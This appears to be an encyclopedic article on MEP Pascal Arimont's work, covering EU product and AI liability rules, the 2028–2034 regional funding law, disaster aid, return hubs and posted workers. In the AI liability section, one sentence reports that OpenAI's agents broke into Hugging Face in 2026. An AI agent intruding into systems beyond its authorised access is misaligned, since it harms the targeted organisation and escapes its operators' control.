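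Austria is late with its bill. Consultation ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent the bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Januschewsky, a blogger and software developer, argues that the new liability matters more than the EU's AI Act for small Austrian firms that build their own programs. One change in the victim's favour is the end of the €500 deduction for property damage, under which the owner of a cheap bicycle could receive nothing.

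It is unclear whether Belgium will meet the deadline. Delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Until a country passes its own law, claimants there generally have to rely on existing national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as their wording permits.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers only some of the harm that AI can do. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover financial loss alone, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so a person wrongly refused a loan by a bank's AI system has no claim under it. Companies cannot claim for their own losses either.

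In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, in which the victim must show that someone acted wrongly. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about AI systems and prove their cases, but left the claims themselves largely to national law. In October 2023, the committees working on product liability deleted a reference to this proposal from the preamble, and the final law does not mention it. The Product Liability Directive could therefore work on its own when the AI Liability Directive failed.

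Members were still divided over the proposed AI liability directive in January 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. The Commission withdrew the proposal later that year as part of its drive to simplify EU law. By then, Arimont had left JURI, the committee in charge of it.

The argument resumed in a plenary debate in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Socialists called for the proposal's return, while the Swedish EPP member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI with a phone charger that explodes at home, for which the manufacturer would have to pay. She and Kokalari had both voted for Arimont and Botoş's text in committee, and the resulting law already treats an AI system much like the charger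 if it injures someone or damages their property.

Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development, where the existing law is weaker. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This could matter if an experimental system causes harm before its release, a problem that Jahangir (2026) raised in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Even if the agents had been on the market, Hugging Face could not have recovered its own losses under the Product Liability Directive, because it is a company.

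## Work in Parliament since the 2024 election

Since voters re-elected him in June 2024, Arimont has worked less on private law. That July he left JURI, kept his seat on REGI and joined the environment and employment committees. He does not seem to have given a public reason for leaving JURI. According to the EPP Group's profile, he also belongs to Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States and co-chairs a cross-party group on disaster management.

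### A single fund for regions, farms and borders

His largest task this term is serving as Parliament's rapporteur for a law on regional funding for 2028–2034. The law covers three instruments. The European Regional Development Fund (ERDF) pays for projects that narrow the gap between richer and poorer regions. The Cohesion Fund supports environmental and transport projects in countries whose national income per head is below 90 percent of the EU average. The third is Interreg, whose current rules Arimont negotiated.

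On 16 July 2025 the Commission proposed putting regional funding into a much larger fund that would also pay for farming, fisheries, migration and border management. Each government would set out its spending in a National and Regional Partnership Plan, while Interreg would keep its own plan. The stated aim was a simpler and more focused budget, according to the European Parliament's *European Fund for Regional Development and Cohesion Fund 2028–2034*. Many regions, which now run their own EU programmes, feared that national ministries would take over.

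The Commission's text sets no separate amount for the ERDF or the Cohesion Fund, although BRF's *Pascal Arimont fordert mehr Mitsprache für Regionen bei EU-Fördermitteln* reported that the Commission had proposed €307 billion for the three instruments, and Arimont's own press release gives the same figure. ELARD (2026), a European network of local rural development groups, published the Commission's text beside the Council's version and Parliament's drafts. Of the €783 billion for national plans, the Commission would guarantee at least €218 billion for less developed regions and €296 billion for agriculture.

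Parliament's draft on the larger fund, which other members are writing, includes €248 billion for the ERDF and €47 billion for the Cohesion Fund. Interreg would add a little over €10 billion, bringing the total close to €307 billion. The figure may therefore be what Parliament's negotiators want rather than what the Commission offered.

### What Arimont wants to change

Members of Parliament's regional development committee (REGI) rejected the design of the next cohesion policy budget before Arimont began writing his report. They told the Cypriot finance minister this on 25 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs reject architecture of next cohesion policy budget proposed by European Commission*. Three weeks later, the committee held its first debate on his file, and members from all sides found the proposal lacking. Agence Europe's *MEPs criticise shortcomings in European Commission’s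 proposal on cohesion funds* reported Arimont's complaint that MEPs would have to "do the work that was not done by the executive body".

He presented his draft report to the committee on 15 July 2026. In the EPP Group's *Meer macht voor de regio's en betere ondersteuning voor plattelandsgebieden* (2026), he said that regions must have a say in how governments spend the billions intended for them. He wants regions and municipalities to take a full part in drawing up, carrying out and amending the programmes, and he does not want national governments to be able to change regional priorities on their own. For instance, if a region had planned a bus link to a hospital, the national government could not drop it halfway through the period to pay for a motorway elsewhere.

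The draft also reserves money for particular purposes:

- At least 10 percent would go to rural development, such as broadband, transport, health care, childcare and local businesses.
- Another 10 percent of the ERDF would go to social and affordable housing.
- At least 13 percent of each country's ERDF money would go to territorial and urban strategies, which are investment plans for a particular area.

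For countries that receive Cohesion Fund money, the draft bases the rural share on both funds combined. If Parliament got the budget it wants, the rural share would be just under €30 billion over seven years.

Local or regional authorities would be responsible for most of the territorial strategies and would choose, or at least help choose, the projects. But the managing authority, which administers the EU money and is often a national ministry, would first decide which strategies to fund.

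Control over the national plan as a whole depends more on the law setting up the larger fund. REGI's rapporteur for that law is Andrey Novakov, a Bulgarian EPP Group member. In Agence Europe's *MEPs insist on guaranteeing role of regions*, he spoke of rejecting plans that fall short on the regions' role. Strong ERDF rules from Arimont will matter less if Novakov and his colleagues fail to secure that role.

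### Arguments over the regions' role

The case for the Commission's model is mainly practical. With one plan, a government can coordinate spending that now runs through separate programmes and move money when needs change. Even organisations that represent local government see some merit in this. Mathias De Clercq, mayor of Ghent and president of Eurocities, backed the simplification in EU Reporter but said that it must not lead to centralisation. The Council of European Municipalities and Regions also welcomed simpler rules but warned against cuts and against separating rural development from regional policy.

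Arimont's main argument is that regions know their own problems best. The Italian conservative Denis Nesci added that without a territorial dimension, regional policy would no longer be worth having at EU level. According to EPP-CoR, Arimont's party colleagues in the European Committee of the Regions, the EU's advisory body of local and regional politicians, also warned against centralisation. Regional and local politicians have an interest in keeping control of the money, so their agreement with him is weak evidence that he is right. The stronger argument is that a government can postpone investment in a thinly populated area with little political risk, because few voters live there.

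The reserved shares fit poorly with this argument. Together they come to 33 percent of the ERDF, although some spending, such as new flats in a village, might count towards more than one share. A region that knows its own needs best might prefer to spend the money on something else. Arimont answers that only a reserved share guarantees that money reaches rural areas. That is plausible, but it means trusting the EU's judgment over the regions' on this point.

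ELARD thinks he should go further. It argues that the Commission's and the Council's versions would mainly benefit cities and their suburbs, and that 10 percent may be too little when nearly 30 percent of EU citizens live in the countryside. It also distinguishes between spending money in rural areas and letting rural people decide how to spend it. A ministry could meet the 10 percent target by building roads without consulting residents. ELARD therefore wants part of the money to go through local action groups, in which councils, businesses and associations choose projects together. In its commentary, ELARD praises Arimont's draft for making this method compulsory, but the draft lists it as only one of three options.

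### Where the file stood in December 2026

The governments had agreed most of their position before Arimont presented his. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 29 June, is a "partial" position because it leaves some passages open, including the clause that places regional funding inside the larger fund. The Council gives more attention than the Commission to regions bordering Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, and would let countries move money between the parts of Interreg. It also asks for urban strategies to remain flexible. ELARD's comparison shows no Council equivalent of the 10 percent for rural areas.

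In July, REGI's members were due to table amendments next. The committee does not seem to have voted by early December 2026, so Arimont probably still had no mandate to negotiate. He has broad support in the committee, and the harder talks will be with the governments, which would have to give up some control. As with Interreg in 2020, the total will depend on the EU's seven-year budget.

### Disaster aid and civil protection

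Arimont's draft would also speed up help after floods and forest fires. A region could redirect part of its ERDF money, with faster approval and simpler advance payments, and the EU could cover up to 95 percent of the cost. He cited the 2021 floods, which devastated parts of eastern Belgium, and said that a region hit by disaster cannot wait months for European aid.

He had a smaller part in the reform of EU civil protection, the system through which countries send each other rescue teams and equipment. Parliament adopted its position on 12 November 2026, allowing talks with the governments to begin. Parliament wants less paperwork for cross-border rescue operations, better early warning and about €12.4 billion for 2028–2034. Lessons from the 2021 floods and a fire in the High Fens, a moor in eastern Belgium, influenced the reform, according to BRF's *Reform des Katastrophenschutzes in der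 EU*.

Arimont attended the plenary debate and welcomed the result in a joint statement with Yvan Verougstraete of the French-speaking party Les Engagés. BRF does not describe him as a negotiator. He co-chairs the Intergroup on Resilience, Disaster Management and Civil Protection, which gives him a platform on the subject but no formal power over the law, because intergroups are informal groups of members from different parties. His draft on regional funding gives him more direct influence over disaster aid.

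### The vote on returning rejected asylum seekers

In June 2026 Parliament gave its final approval to a regulation meant to speed up the return of people with no right to stay in the EU. Only about one in four people ordered to leave do so. Under certain conditions, the regulation lets countries send rejected asylum seekers to centres outside the EU, called "return hubs".

Arimont voted against Parliament's negotiating position in March but abstained in June. He explained the change in BRF's *Neue EU-Rückführungsverordnung erleichtert Abschiebungen*, saying that members had negotiated the March text partly with the extreme right, whereas the extreme right no longer played a role in the talks between Parliament and the Council that produced the final deal.

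He still could not vote in favour, because the regulation does not exclude families with children. Human rights organisations and churches had warned that the hubs might violate children's rights. Arimont was open to the hubs in principle, but said that everyone held there must have the same rights as in Europe, which he expected to be difficult. He also supported tougher return rules in general and argued that ignoring people's worries about migration had strengthened right-wing populists in many countries.

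His two votes are consistent if the way a majority forms matters as much as the text. His change of vote is harder to defend on the text alone, since his objection about children remained. An abstention also has less effect than a vote against, because such a deal passes if more members vote for it than against it.

### Posted workers

On the employment committee, Arimont negotiated for the EPP Group on plans for an online platform for companies that send staff to work temporarily in another EU country. A roofing firm from Eupen with jobs in Aachen and Luxembourg has to use a different form for each country and enter much of the same information twice. The platform will offer one standard form in all 24 official languages. Parliament approved it by a large majority in October 2026, and Arimont expects it to open at the end of 2027, according to BRF's *Entsendungen einfacher melden*.

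Countries can choose whether to join, and critics fear that too few will. For firms in the German-speaking Community, the benefit depends largely on whether Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands join. Arimont said that Belgium, which receives many posted workers, had insisted on keeping its powers to check wages, working hours and safety. The negotiators left those powers in place partly to persuade more countries to join.

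He has also promoted vocational training. At the event on skilled trades in December 2026, he called for countries to recognise each other's vocational qualifications more readily, which would help people in border regions.

### Competition and consumer questions

In October 2024 Arimont called for an inquiry into Liberty Media, the American company that owns Formula One and was buying MotoGP, the leading motorcycle racing championship. The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation of the purchase that December and approved it without conditions in June 2025. EU merger rules required the Commission to review the deal regardless of his request.

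He returned to competition policy in March 2026 with a written question to the Commission about a German inquiry into Amazon's pricing practices, according to the European Parliament's website. In another question that month, he argued that geo-blocking, where websites refuse or redirect customers based on their location, restricts the rights of linguistic minorities. A German speaker in Eupen, for example, may find that a German-language service accepts only customers in Germany. A third question dealt with the EU's media freedom law. Members can use written questions to put a problem on record and get an answer, but the Commission does not have to act on the problem.

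Arimont played an even smaller part in work on air passenger rights and the circular economy. In July 2026 he supported new air passenger rules and praised them in a statement, Ostbelgien Direkt reported. The rules keep compensation of up to €600 for long delays and require airlines to tell passengers how to claim it. In October he visited the manufacturer NMC in Eynatten and promised to bring what he had learned into the talks on a planned circular economy law, according to BRF's *Beratungen über Kreislaufwirtschaft*. He and federal MP Luc Frank, who went with him, said that general rules do not always suit makers of niche products.
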